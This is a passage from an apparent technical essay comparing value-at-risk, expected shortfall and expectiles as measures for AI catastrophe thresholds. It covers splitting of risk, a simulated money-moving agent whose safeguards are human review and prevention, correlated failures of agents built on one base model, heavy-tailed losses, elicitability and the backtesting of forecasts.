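The same arithmetic applies to any separate limit. A system with a 6% chance per year of killing 1,000 people has a 99% VaR of 1,000. If the company replaced it with ten independent systems that each had a 0.6% chance, each system's VaR would be zero, but the chance of at least one disaster a year would still be 5.8%. With a hundred such systems, whether from one company or fifty, that chance would be 45%. The VaR could also be zero for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control when each is assessed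 separately, even if the company's total VaR is not zero. The original system would itself have a VaR of zero if the period were a month, because a 6% chance per year is about 0.5% per month.

ES is subadditive, which can be explained by an imaginary opponent who may change the probabilities of the outcomes but may not make any outcome more than a hundred times as likely as before. The 99% ES is the highest expected harm this opponent can reach. For one system in the example, the opponent raises the chance of disaster from 0.6% to 60%, which gives 600 deaths. For two systems together, the opponent has to choose one set of probabilities for both, so the expected harm from each system can be no higher than if the opponent had targeted it alone. The expected total harm is the sum of these two, so it can't exceed the sum of the separate ES values.

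Artzner and colleagues showed that coherent measures in general can be built this way, by taking the highest expected loss across a set of scenarios. A regulator could use this when forecasters disagree, because the highest of several teams' estimates of expected harm is also a coherent measure.

However, replacing VaR with ES does not by itself prevent splitting. If every model may have an ES of up to 1,000 deaths, a hundred models may have up to 100,000 between them. To prevent this, the regulator has to set a limit B on the total ES and divide it among the activities. If every activity stays within its share, the ES of the total is at most B, however the failures are related. The same is true of expected harm. The company frameworks set thresholds for each company separately, so they would not limit the total even if they used a coherent measure.

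Dividing up an ES limit can also be too strict. Ten independent systems like those in the example have ES values that add up to 6,000, but their combined ES is about 1,160. A regulator who knew the systems were independent could safely allow more of them.

Some researchers doubt that subadditivity should be required. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) cites Danielsson and colleagues, who found that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and Heyde and colleagues, who would require subadditivity only for risks that rise and fall together. These objections are more reasonable for a bank with thousands of positions and weekly losses than for catastrophe thresholds, which deal with the rare, all-or-nothing losses for which VaR is most likely to violate subadditivity. The weaker axiom also would not cover independent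 systems like those in the example.

### A simulated agent that passes on VaR and fails on ES

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of an AI agent that handles customer operations and can move money. Each session has 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. An attacker interferes in 3% of sessions. In those sessions, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the loss falls from 85% to 25%, and the harm reaches 2.5 times as far. Some of the harmful actions are irreversible transfers to outside accounts, with a median of $80,000. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's parameters to be plausible and did not estimate them from data, so the dollar figures don't measure how risky real agents are.

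The attack makes harm more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach at the same time, so multiplying the averages of these factors underestimates the expected loss. The product is $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation is $1,775. Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime also multiplies averages, so it could underestimate harm in the same way if the most successful attacks are also the most damaging.

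Without safeguards, the 99% VaR was about $17,000 per session and the ES was about $166,000. The limit was $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee then increased together the amount of human review and the ability to reverse actions. VaR fell below the limit, but ES levelled off above it.

This is because review makes irreversible transfers rarer but not smaller. Once they occur in fewer than 1% of sessions, they can lie entirely beyond VaR, but they still count towards ES. Reviewers in the simulation stop 90% of the harmful actions they look at, but they can't look at everything. With review alone, about 0.066% of sessions still ended in an irreversible transfer. Those sessions make up 6.6% of the worst 1%, and at $80,000 each they add about $5,300 to ES, which is twice the limit before counting any other harm.

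This remaining rate also shows the danger of setting limits per session. Review was enough to keep the simulated agent within its second limit, a 0.1% chance of an irreversible transfer in any session, but at a million sessions a year the agent would still make about 660 such transfers annually.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a lower bound on ES in a simpler model. Let θ be the smallest possible irreversible loss and p the probability of one under the worst attack they consider. Then, without preventive controls,

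ES_α(L) ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1 − α))

The proof relies on monotonicity. At best, review and reversibility remove all the recoverable harm. A loss of at least θ still occurs with probability p, and the total loss is never smaller than this remainder. The ES of the total is therefore at least the ES of an all-or-nothing loss of θ, which is the right-hand side. With θ at $50,000 and p at about 0.6%, the bound is about $29,700, or twelve times the limit. A designer can calculate it before testing any safeguards. The actual minimum in the numerical example was higher, at about $148,000, because most of the irreversible transfers were well above $50,000.

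The bound assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible act, whereas reviewers in the simulation could block transfers. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of the acts, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. At q = 90% it is about $2,970, still slightly above the limit. To bring the actual minimum of $148,000 below $2,500, review would have to stop more than 98.3% of the acts. Two independent checks that each caught 90% would stop 99%, which would be enough if little other harm remained. Without the assumption, then, whether any amount of review is enough depends on how good the review is and on whether an attacker who gets past one check is more likely to get past the next.

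The assumption holds in systems where staff read the logs after the money has gone. It seems false where someone must approve each payment beforehand, but Nagaraj and Lee count a separate authorisation outside the agent as prevention, not review. Their conclusion that only prevention works therefore depends partly on how they define prevention.

When Nagaraj and Lee add prevention to the model, the ES limit is much stricter than the probability limit. It requires the company to make about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, compared with about 90% under the probability limit. They note that other parameters could reverse this order.

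### Many agents on one model

Subadditivity puts a ceiling on the total risk, but how close the total comes to that ceiling depends on whether failures coincide. Nagaraj and Lee compare the buffer a single agent needs to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level with the buffer needed per agent in groups of 256. A single agent needs $2,245. If the 256 agents fail independently, each needs only $153, because a bad session for one is usually an ordinary session for the others. If they share one base model, each still needs $782. That is about a third of what a single agent needs, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they say that such a group gets essentially no benefit from diversification.

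Their theorem explains why the figure stops falling. Suppose each agent's loss is the sum of a shared shock, which costs every agent M with probability p, and an independent loss with mean μ. If p is at most 1 − α, then as the number of agents grows, the ES per agent approaches

M × p/(1 − α) + μ

The independent losses average out, but the shared shock does not. Suppose a flaw in the shared model has a 0.5% chance per year of costing $1,000 per agent, and there are no other losses. The expected loss is $5 per agent, while the 99% ES is $500 per agent whether there are ten agents or ten million.

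For irreversible harm, again assuming that review cannot stop the act, Nagaraj and Lee find that a company can lower this floor only by preventing the act or by exposing fewer agents to the shared shock. Moving half of the exposed agents to unrelated models helps as much as preventing half of the additional harm from the shock. But using different models may not be enough if the agents react to one another, because agents that copy each other more under stress share a risk even when no two run on the same model.

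A limit on each deployment would therefore miss much of the risk from a popular model. If a thousand firms build products on the same model, a flaw in that model is one large risk, and a limit on the model itself would control that risk better. In a related point about banks, Cont and colleagues argue that the distribution of a bank's own losses is not enough to assess its exposure to systemic risk, and that those losses must be looked at jointly with outside risk factors.

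### Sensitivity to a single data point

ES has drawbacks too, and the best known is that it depends heavily on the largest losses in the data. Cont and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, supplied by the French bank Société Générale. The 99% VaR was $8.887 million, and the ES was close to it at $9.291 million. They then added one more loss to the data and varied its size. As this loss grew, its effect on ES kept growing, while its effect on VaR stayed small.

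With 1,000 scenarios, ES at 99% is the average of the ten largest losses, so each extra dollar on one of them adds about ten cents to ES. A new loss of $20 million would raise ES by about 12%, and a new loss of $1 billion would raise it more than tenfold. VaR would barely change in either case.

Cont and colleagues call an estimate robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the estimate. They prove that no measure in a broad class, weighted averages of VaR at different levels, can be both robust and subadditive. Such an average is subadditive only if the weights never decrease as the losses get worse, but it is robust only if the most extreme losses have no weight.

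One compromise is to leave out the very worst outcomes, for example by averaging VaR from 99% to 99.9%. This measure is robust but no longer coherent, and it is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because the worst 0.1% of outcomes may contain the whole catastrophe.

The robustness of VaR is less of an advantage for AI than these results suggest, because it is a property of estimates taken directly from past data. When Cont and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the losses, the influence of a single extreme loss on the estimate grew with the square of that loss, for both VaR and ES. No one has a long record of AI catastrophes, so VaR estimates for them would also have to come from models.

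VaR is also not robust when the loss distribution has a gap at the chosen level, which all-or-nothing disasters can easily produce. Suppose a disaster would kill 100,000 people, and one expert puts its probability at 0.9% while another says 1.1%. The first expert's 99% VaR is zero and the second's is 100,000, while their 99% ES estimates are 90,000 and 100,000. For this kind of harm, a small disagreement about probability can change VaR much more than ES. ES is still sensitive to the size of the disaster, and multiplying the death toll by ten multiplies ES by ten.

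### When the average loss is infinite

The sensitivity of ES is more serious when very large losses are relatively common. The standard model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is proportional to 1/x^a. The index a plays the same role as the slope of an F/N line, so a lower a makes very large losses relatively more common.

For a Pareto tail, VaR at level u is proportional to (1 − u)^(−1/a). Averaging this over all levels from α to 1 gives

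ES_α = a/(a − 1) × VaR_α

ES is therefore 3 times VaR at a = 1.5 and 11 times VaR at a = 1.1, and the ratio grows without bound as a falls towards 1. VaR is finite for every a, but ES and expected harm are both infinite when a is 1 or less. Reducing the scale of the activity a millionfold would still leave them infinite, so a limit on either would forbid the activity at any scale.

Infinite means can arise from simple calculations, and researchers have used models with infinite means for real risks. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by it. The result exceeds 100 about once in a hundred tries and a million about once in a million, and its mean is infinite. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined the implications of such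 models for banks' operational losses, including those from fraud and failed systems. Wang, in *Infinite-mean Pareto distributions*, lists earthquakes, nuclear power accidents and cyber risk among the areas where researchers have used infinite-mean models. Cyber risk and serious accidents are also among the harms that AI thresholds are meant to limit.

Spreading a risk across many sources can make large losses more likely when the mean loss is infinite. Suppose the tail index a is 0.5, and one source of loss is replaced with 100 independent sources, each a hundredth of the size. To cause a given large loss, a small source has to reach a point 100 times further out in its own distribution, which is only ten times less likely at this index. A loss that large from at least one of the 100 sources is therefore about ten times as likely as it was from the single source. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean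 Pareto models* (2025) shows that, for a class of losses that includes these, decision makers with any well-defined monotone risk measure prefer not to diversify.

Another objection to subadditivity concerns very heavy-tailed losses. Cont and colleagues cite Ibragimov and Walden, who found that diversification can increase the tail risk of such losses, which would make the axiom unnatural for them. ES still formally satisfies the axiom, but only trivially, because both sides of the inequality are infinite. The result also limits what Nagaraj and Lee's theorem can show about independent failures, because the theorem assumes that the losses specific to each agent have finite variance. Without that assumption, using many different models might not average those losses out.

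Even when the average is finite, estimating ES can take a very large amount of data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the average of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)), where n is the number of observations. The paper also proves that no method can do better in general. For a Pareto tail with a between 1 and 2, λ can be almost a − 1, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data at a = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at a = 1.1.

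Mulumudi and colleagues also show that a single observation can reverse a choice between two options based on estimated ES, even when one option is in fact clearly better. The chance of this shrinks as data accumulate, but only slowly when tails are heavy. A company that compared two sets of safeguards by estimated ES could therefore choose the worse set because of one unusual incident.

### A cap at the world's population

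The average number of deaths cannot be infinite, because no disaster can kill more than about 8 billion people. Capping losses at that number makes ES finite for every tail index a, though how much the cap changes ES depends on a. In the following illustration, the 99% VaR is 1,000 deaths and the losses above it follow a Pareto tail. The capped ES counts every loss above 8 billion as 8 billion.

| Index a | ES without a cap | ES with the cap |
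|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 17,000 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 5.7 million |

The cap hardly matters at a = 1.5, because disasters near 8 billion deaths are too unlikely to affect the average. At lower indexes, it makes ES usable again and restores a real ceiling on combined risks. But the result then depends on an index that nobody can measure well for AI. Even with good data, it would be hard to tell an index of 1.1 from one of 0.9, yet the capped ES is more than four times as high at 0.9.

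At a = 0.5, half of the capped ES comes from the single outcome in which everyone dies. The model gives that outcome a probability of about 3.5 in a million per year by extending a curve from much smaller disasters, with no observations near that size. The cap counts only people alive today, and it would be higher if L included future generations. At this index, a cap 100 times as high makes ES about ten times as large but leaves the 99% VaR at 1,000 deaths.

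## Elicitability, and why expected shortfall lacks it

When a small change in the tail index can change ES fourfold, forecasters will disagree, and a regulator would want to use later losses to find out whose forecasts were better. The usual method is to use a scoring function S(x, y), which assigns a penalty based on the forecast x and the loss y that followed. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

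A scoring function penalizes a forecast based on the loss that later occurs. The penalty is fair if a forecaster who knows the true distribution of the loss can minimize the expected penalty only by reporting the true value of the risk measure. A risk measure is elicitable if a single scoring function meets this condition for every distribution under consideration.

When the score doesn't match the measure being forecast, a forecaster who ignores the data can beat one who is well informed. Gneiting (2009) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew how the values were generated and reported the true mean each day. Two others ignored the data, one always forecasting 5 and the other 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the constant forecast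 of 5 and 7.61 for the constant forecast of 0.05. But on absolute error, the constant forecast of 0.05 did slightly better than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards reporting the median and the informed forecaster had reported the mean.

### Scores for the mean and for VaR

Squared error, (x − y)², elicits the mean. The expected penalty for a forecast x is

E[(x − L)²] = (x − E[L])² + Var(L)

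The variance of L does not depend on the forecast, so the penalty is lowest when x equals E[L]. With a Pareto tail index between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and expected squared error cannot distinguish between forecasts. Brehmer (2017) proves in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that other scores still elicit the mean as long as it is finite. An exceedance probability is elicitable too, because it is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the loss exceeds the stated size and 0 otherwise.

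VaR needs a lopsided penalty, known as the pinball loss. If the loss is above the forecast, the penalty is α × (y − x), and otherwise it is (1 − α) × (x − y). At the 99% level, a forecast that is a dollar too low costs 99 cents and one that is a dollar too high costs one cent. Suppose a forecaster considers raising x by a small amount. This saves α per dollar if the loss turns out to be above x, and costs 1 − α per dollar if it does not. The two effects balance when

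α × P(L > x) = (1 − α) × P(L ≤ x)

which holds exactly when P(L > x) = 1 − α. For a loss with a single such x, that x is the VaR.

Even when a measure is elicitable, scoring its forecasts may not help a regulator tell forecasters apart. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.9%, both report a 99% VaR of zero, so they receive the same penalty every year, whether or not a disaster occurs.

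### The mixture condition

Osband showed in a 1985 doctoral thesis that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, every mixture of them must have that value too. Suppose a score elicits the measure and two distributions both have the value t. Reporting t then gives the lowest expected penalty under either distribution. If a coin toss, fair or biased, decides which distribution the loss comes from, the expected penalty for any report is a weighted average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so t is still the best report. Since the score elicits the measure, t must be the measure's value for the mixture.

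ES does not meet this condition. At a tail level of 50%, ES is the average of the worst half of outcomes. We can then compare a certain loss of 2 with a gamble that usually loses 1 and sometimes loses 3.

| | Certain loss | Gamble | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 1 | 0 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Chance of losing 2 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Chance of losing 3 | 0 | 25% | 12.5% |
| ES at 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

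The worst half of the gamble is a 25% chance of losing 3 and a 25% chance of losing 1, which average 2. The worst half of the mixture is a 12.5% chance of losing 3 and a 37.5% chance of losing 2, which average (0.375 + 0.75) ÷ 0.5 = 2.25. The mixture's worst half excludes every outcome in which the gamble loses only 1. Any score that made 2 the best report for both the certain loss and the gamble would also make 2 the best report for the mixture, whose ES is 2.25, so no score can elicit ES.

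Gneiting proved this with similar pairs of distributions at other tail levels, and the result became well known when his paper appeared in a journal in 2011. But Ziegel (2013) notes in *Coherence and elicitability* that Weber had already published an example of ES violating the mixture condition in 2006, in work on whether risk measures stay consistent over time. Ziegel also showed that, apart from the mean, no weighted average of ES at several levels is elicitable, and neither is the worst case.

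### Averaging two experts' risk models

The mixture condition matters in practice because a regulator who consults two experts and doesn't know which is right may well average their models. In an invented example, Expert A gives a deployment a 2% chance per year of killing 1,000 people, and Expert B gives it a 0.1% chance per year of killing 10,000. Both models have a 99% ES of 1,000 deaths.

With equal weights, the averaged model has a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.05% chance of 10,000. The larger disaster makes up a twentieth of the worst 1% of outcomes and the smaller one makes up the rest, so ES is 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,450 deaths. Under a limit of 1,200, the deployment passes on each expert's model but fails on the averaged model.

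This result is reasonable, since a regulator who can't rule out either expert has to worry about both the likelier disaster and the larger one. But a rule must specify whether to average the models or the ES figures. Averaging the figures never gives a higher answer than averaging the models, because ES is the minimum of an expression over trial cut-offs. For each cut-off, the expression for the averaged model is the average of the two experts' expressions, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minimums. A company that could choose the method afterwards would therefore prefer to average the figures. With expected harm the two methods always agree, and here both give 15 deaths. With VaR they can differ, but the averaged model's VaR always lies between the experts' values.

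### VaR and ES as a pair

Ziegel's 2013 paper left open whether one score could elicit VaR and ES together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that it can, provided the average loss is finite and only one number qualifies as the VaR. The variance was a precedent, since it is elicitable together with the mean but not alone. A certain loss of 0 and a certain loss of 10 both have a variance of zero, while their even mixture has a variance of 25.

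Many scores work for VaR and ES. One of them, which Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, use in a slightly different form, is

S(v, e, y) = (1/e) × [v + max(0, y − v)/(1 − α)] + ln e

where v is the VaR forecast, e is the ES forecast, which must be positive, and y is the loss. The expected value of the square bracket is the expression that gives ES when minimised over trial cut-offs, with v as the cut-off. It is lowest when v is the true VaR, and its value there is the true ES. So whatever e the forecaster reports, the best v is the true VaR. The expected penalty is then

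ES/e + ln e

The slope of this penalty with respect to e is (e − ES)/e², which is negative when e is below the true ES and positive when e is above it. The penalty is therefore lowest when e equals the true ES.

The counterexample does not violate the mixture condition for the pair (VaR, ES), because its distributions have the same ES but different VaRs. At the 50% level, the certain loss has a VaR of 2 and the gamble has a VaR of 1. Experts A and B also agree on ES but not on VaR, which is 1,000 deaths for A and zero for B. If two experts agree on both numbers, averaging their models leaves ES unchanged. A regulator who wants to compare ES forecasts should therefore ask for VaR forecasts as well. According to Fissler and Ziegel, *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) had already observed that ES becomes elicitable once VaR is held fixed.

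The choice of score still matters, because valid scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. Nolde and Ziegel recommend scores whose rankings stay the same when the unit changes. The score above has this property, since switching from dollars to millions of dollars changes every forecaster's penalty by the same constant. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Székely, 2014) gives an earlier joint score for VaR and ES, which requires ES to be less than some fixed multiple of VaR. That would rule it out for most catastrophe thresholds, because when VaR is zero, no multiple of it exceeds ES.

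### Expectiles

Another way out is to replace ES with a coherent measure that is elicitable alone. Ziegel proved that, among measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the loss, expectiles are the only ones with both properties. The expectile at level τ is the number x for which

τ × E[max(0, L − x)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(0, x − L)]

The left side weights the average amount by which losses exceed x, and the right side weights the average amount by which they fall short of x. At τ = 50% the expectile is the mean, and as τ rises it moves towards the worst outcomes. The matching score is squared error, multiplied by τ when the loss is above the forecast and by 1 − τ when it is below.

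| Measure | Coherent | Elicitable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | No | Yes |
| ES | Yes | Only together with VaR |
| Expectile, τ of 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | No |

For a disaster that kills D people with probability p and otherwise causes no deaths, solving the equation gives

x = D × τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

Nolde and Ziegel set the expectile level at τ = 99.855%, which gives about the same value as a 99% VaR when losses are normally distributed. At this level, a 0.6% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expectile of about 806, compared with a 99% ES of 600 and a VaR of zero. Unlike ES, the expectile always rises as a disaster becomes more likely, but the rise can be tiny. For a disaster that kills 100,000 people, raising the chance from 2% to 20% raises the expectile only from about 93,000 to 99,000.

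Expectiles are hard to explain to anyone who has to comply with a limit, because a level of 99.855% doesn't correspond to a fixed share of outcomes. The chance that a loss exceeds the expectile depends on the shape of the distribution, so supervisors couldn't check forecasts by counting exceptions against a fixed rate, as they do with VaR. The expectile also depends on the mean, not just the tail, so a company could lower it by reducing everyday harm without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

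A more technical objection is that expectiles can show a diversification benefit where there is none. Suppose one disaster has a 10% chance of happening and kills 1,000 people. A second, which also kills 1,000, has a 1% chance and happens only when the first does, so it does nothing to spread the risk. At τ = 90%, their expectiles are 500 and about 83, which sum to about 583, but the expectile of the total is 550. ES at 90% adds up exactly, with 1,000 and 100 for the separate disasters and 1,100 for both.

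In 2013, Ziegel thought expectiles deserved further study because of their statistical properties. The case for them weakened two years later, when researchers found that regulators could score ES by collecting one extra number. Expectiles also don't help with very heavy tails, because they exist only when the mean is finite.

### Does a backtest need an elicitable measure?

Bank risk managers learned of Gneiting's result just as the Basel Committee was considering replacing VaR with ES. According to *Back-testing expected shortfall*, the magazine version of Acerbi and Székely's 2014 paper, the result spread the belief that ES could not be backtested, and critics used it against the Committee's choice. The argument was that backtests require an elicitable measure, and ES is not elicitable.

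The argument conflates checking whether losses are compatible with a single forecaster's forecasts with ranking two forecasters by whose forecasts were better. Only ranking needs a scoring function. The standard test of VaR checks forecasts without one, since supervisors count the days on which losses exceed the forecast. Although VaR is elicitable, this test does not rely on that property.

Acerbi and Székely, then at the financial firm MSCI, centred their reply on this distinction. They proposed three tests of ES forecasts, found them more powerful than the Basel test of VaR, and noted that one needs no more stored data than an ordinary VaR backtest. They considered elicitability relevant to selecting models but "almost irrelevant" to choosing a regulatory measure. Acerbi argued the same in a talk at Imperial College London, where he accepted that a joint score for VaR and ES might help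 with model selection, but not that it mattered to the regulatory debate.

Acerbi and Székely's later paper, *General properties of backtestable statistics* (2017), complicates this reply by defining a backtest more strictly, as a quantity computed only from the forecast of the measure and the loss. Its expected value must be zero when the forecast is right and must always rise or always fall as the forecast increases. Under this definition, elicitability is a necessary condition, so ES is not backtestable. Tests of ES can still work, because they generally use additional information, such as the VaR forecast. But they cannot test the ES forecast alone, and an error in the VaR forecast can make a correct ES forecast look wrong.

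Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agreed that elicitability is not relevant to checking one forecaster, but objected that checking is not enough for a regulator. A bank whose own model fails the test has to fall back on a standard method, which might fail the same test or be even worse. A pass means only that the data did not refute the model, which could still be wrong.

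They illustrated the problem with a simulation of 250 trading days, repeated 10,000 times. Each day's return varied around a mean that changed from day to day. One forecaster knew the day's mean, while the other knew only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank was the informed forecaster, the ordinary and comparative tests gave similar results, and the bank passed in roughly 87% to 94% of runs. When the bank was the uninformed forecaster, the ordinary tests tended to accept its model even though a better one was available. The bank's forecasts were too high on some days and too low on others, but losses exceeded them at the right rate in the long run.

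Fissler and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative backtest, which uses a joint score to compare the bank's forecasts of VaR and ES with those of a standard method. To pass, the bank has to show that its average penalty is significantly lower than the standard method's. It fails if its penalty is significantly higher. If the difference is not significant, the supervisor investigates further.

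The claim that ES can't be backtested is therefore wrong, but elicitability matters more than Acerbi and Székely allowed. A regulator who receives one risk estimate from an AI company and another from an independent evaluator needs to know which to rely on, and Ziegel warns against ranking estimates by ordinary backtest results. The joint score makes a ranking possible. Both Gneiting and Ziegel also suggest asking forecasters for the whole probability distribution and scoring that instead, so that the comparison doesn't depend on whether a particular measure is elicitable.

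### When harm is rare, ES can be scored alone

For many AI thresholds the problem disappears, because ES fails the mixture condition only if at least one of the distributions gives harm a probability above 1 − α. Expert A, for example, put the chance of disaster at 2%, which is above the 1% tail. If every forecaster puts the chance of any harm at or below 1 − α, then ES is E[L]/(1 − α), a fixed multiple of the mean. Gneiting's paper includes a proof that rescaling an elicitable measure in this way leaves it elicitable. At the 99% level, a suitable score is

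S(x, y) = (x/100 − y)²

which is squared error applied to the expected harm that the ES forecast x implies. The score depends on the restriction. A forecaster who believed in a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths would minimise the expected penalty by reporting 2,000, although the true ES is 1,000.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of data. Suppose a disaster would kill 1,000 people, and one forecaster puts its yearly chance at 0.1% while another puts it at 0.5%. Their ES forecasts are 100 and 500 deaths. In each year without a disaster, the lower forecast receives a penalty of 1 and the higher one a penalty of 25. In a year with a disaster, the lower forecast's penalty would be about 8,000 larger than the higher one's, enough to reverse the ranking even after decades without a disaster. But if the true chance is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance of no disaster in 50 years. The forecaster who understated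 the risk fivefold would then have the better score every year.

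## How forecasts of VaR and ES are tested against losses

Banks have far more data than forecasters of rare disasters, because they forecast their losses every trading day and soon learn the actual losses. But a year has only about 250 trading days, and losses should exceed the 99% VaR on only two or three of them. Much of the difficulty in testing these forecasts comes from having so few such days.

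### Counting exceptions

An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the forecast VaR. If a bank's 99% VaR forecasts are right, a supervisor should expect 2.5 of them in 250 days. If exceptions are also independent of one another, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses this formula to work out how often a supervisor would make a mistake. Suppose the supervisor rejects every model with five or more exceptions. A correct model has that many 10.8% of the time. A model with twice the proper exception rate has four or fewer, and so passes, 43.9% of the time.

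| Reject at | Correct model rejected | Model with 2% exceptions accepted | Model with 3% exceptions accepted | Model with 5% exceptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 91.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No cut-off makes both kinds of mistake rare, though more data would help. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would reject a correct model about 8% of the time and accept a model with twice the proper exception rate about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its portfolio and its model.

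The Committee therefore uses two cut-offs to create three zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (called yellow in older versions), and ten or more in the red zone. The amber zone starts at five because a correct model has five or fewer exceptions at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts at ten because the probability of ten or fewer is at least 99.99%.

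The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Supervisors multiply the bank's risk estimate by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and by 2.00 in the red zone, where they may also forbid the bank to use the model. The Committee intends the increases to restore a 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the VaR the bank reports as 99% is really a 98% VaR. For normally distributed losses, the true 99% VaR would be about 13% higher, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that losses with fatter tails may need a larger increase.

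A bank has to count its exceptions twice, once using each day's actual trading result and once using the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The second count is a cleaner test of the model, because the forecast is made before the next day's trades. The higher count determines the zone. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a day with a missing result or forecast also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by omitting data.

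### Exceptions that cluster

The binomial formula assumes that an exception today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. This assumption fails if a bank is slow to raise its VaR when markets become turbulent. Suppose a bank has a 0.2% chance of an exception on each of 225 calm days and an 8.2% chance on each of 25 consecutive turbulent days. It would expect 2.5 exceptions in the year, which is the right number, but about two of them would fall within the same five weeks, leaving the bank little time to rebuild its capital.

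Kupiec published the standard test of the exception rate in 1995, and Christoffersen added a test of independence in 1998 (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022, *E-backtesting*). Christoffersen's test compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that don't. With a correct 99% model, both rates should be 1%. But a year with three exceptions has at most three days that follow one, so the test has little power over a single year.

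Basel's zones depend only on the number of exceptions, although banks must document and explain each one. Moldenhauer and Pitera (2018) say in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall: a simple recipe?* that people typically look at a chart to judge whether exceptions are independent.

### Testing the size of the losses

Two banks with three exceptions each are both in the green zone, even if one lost 1% more than its VaR each time and the other lost ten times its VaR. A test of ES has to use the size of the losses.

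The best known of Acerbi and Székely's three tests adds up the losses on exception days, each divided by that day's ES forecast:

Z = 1 − (sum of L/e over exception days) / (n × (1 − α))

Here n is the number of days and e is the ES forecast. If the forecasts are right, there should be about n × (1 − α) exceptions, and the loss on those days should equal the ES on average, so Z is zero on average. A clearly negative Z suggests the bank has understated its risk.

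In an invented example, a bank forecasts a VaR of 10 and an ES of 15 on each of ten days, at a tail level of 80%. The four largest losses are 28, 14, 9 and 8. Two of these exceed the VaR, which is the expected number, and

Z = 1 − (28/15 + 14/15) / 2 = −0.4

The average loss on the exception days was 21, 40% more than the forecast ES. Ten days are far too few to draw a conclusion. Even over 250 days at a level of 97.5%, with normally distributed losses, a correct model gives a Z below about −0.7 in roughly one year out of twenty. A supervisor limiting false alarms to that rate would therefore accept a Z of −0.4.

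Z depends on both the number of exceptions and their size. Three exceptions of 14 would also have given −0.4, even though each is smaller than the forecast ES. Another of the three tests divides by the actual number of exceptions, so it measures only their size and makes sense only alongside a test of VaR. It gives −0.4 for losses of 28 and 14 but +0.07 for three losses of 14. The remaining test finds where each loss fell in that day's forecast distribution and uses these ranks to estimate what the ES should have been, so the bank must store its whole forecast distribution every day.

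Moldenhauer and Pitera suggest a simpler test that doesn't use the VaR forecast. They subtract each day's loss from its ES forecast, then add up the leftover amounts, starting from the worst day, and count how many days the total stays negative. In the example, the four lowest amounts are −13, 1, 6 and 7, so the running total is −13, −12, −6 and 1. The total is negative for three days out of ten, or 30%, when it should be about 20%. The method is easy to explain to a bank's managers, but it assumes that the leftover amounts on bad days are independent and follow the same distribution throughout the year.

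### When the VaR forecast is wrong

An error in the VaR forecast can badly distort Acerbi and Székely's Z. Suppose losses are normally distributed and a bank's 97.5% ES forecast is exactly right, but its VaR forecast is 10% too low. Too many losses then count as exceptions, and Z averages −0.44. If the VaR forecast is 10% too high, Z averages +0.33, which could hide an ES forecast that is much too low.

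In later work, which Risk.net described in *Backtesting expected shortfall: mission accomplished?*, Acerbi and Székely reduced this problem by comparing the ES forecast with a "realised ES". For each day it is

v + max(0, L − v) / (1 − α)

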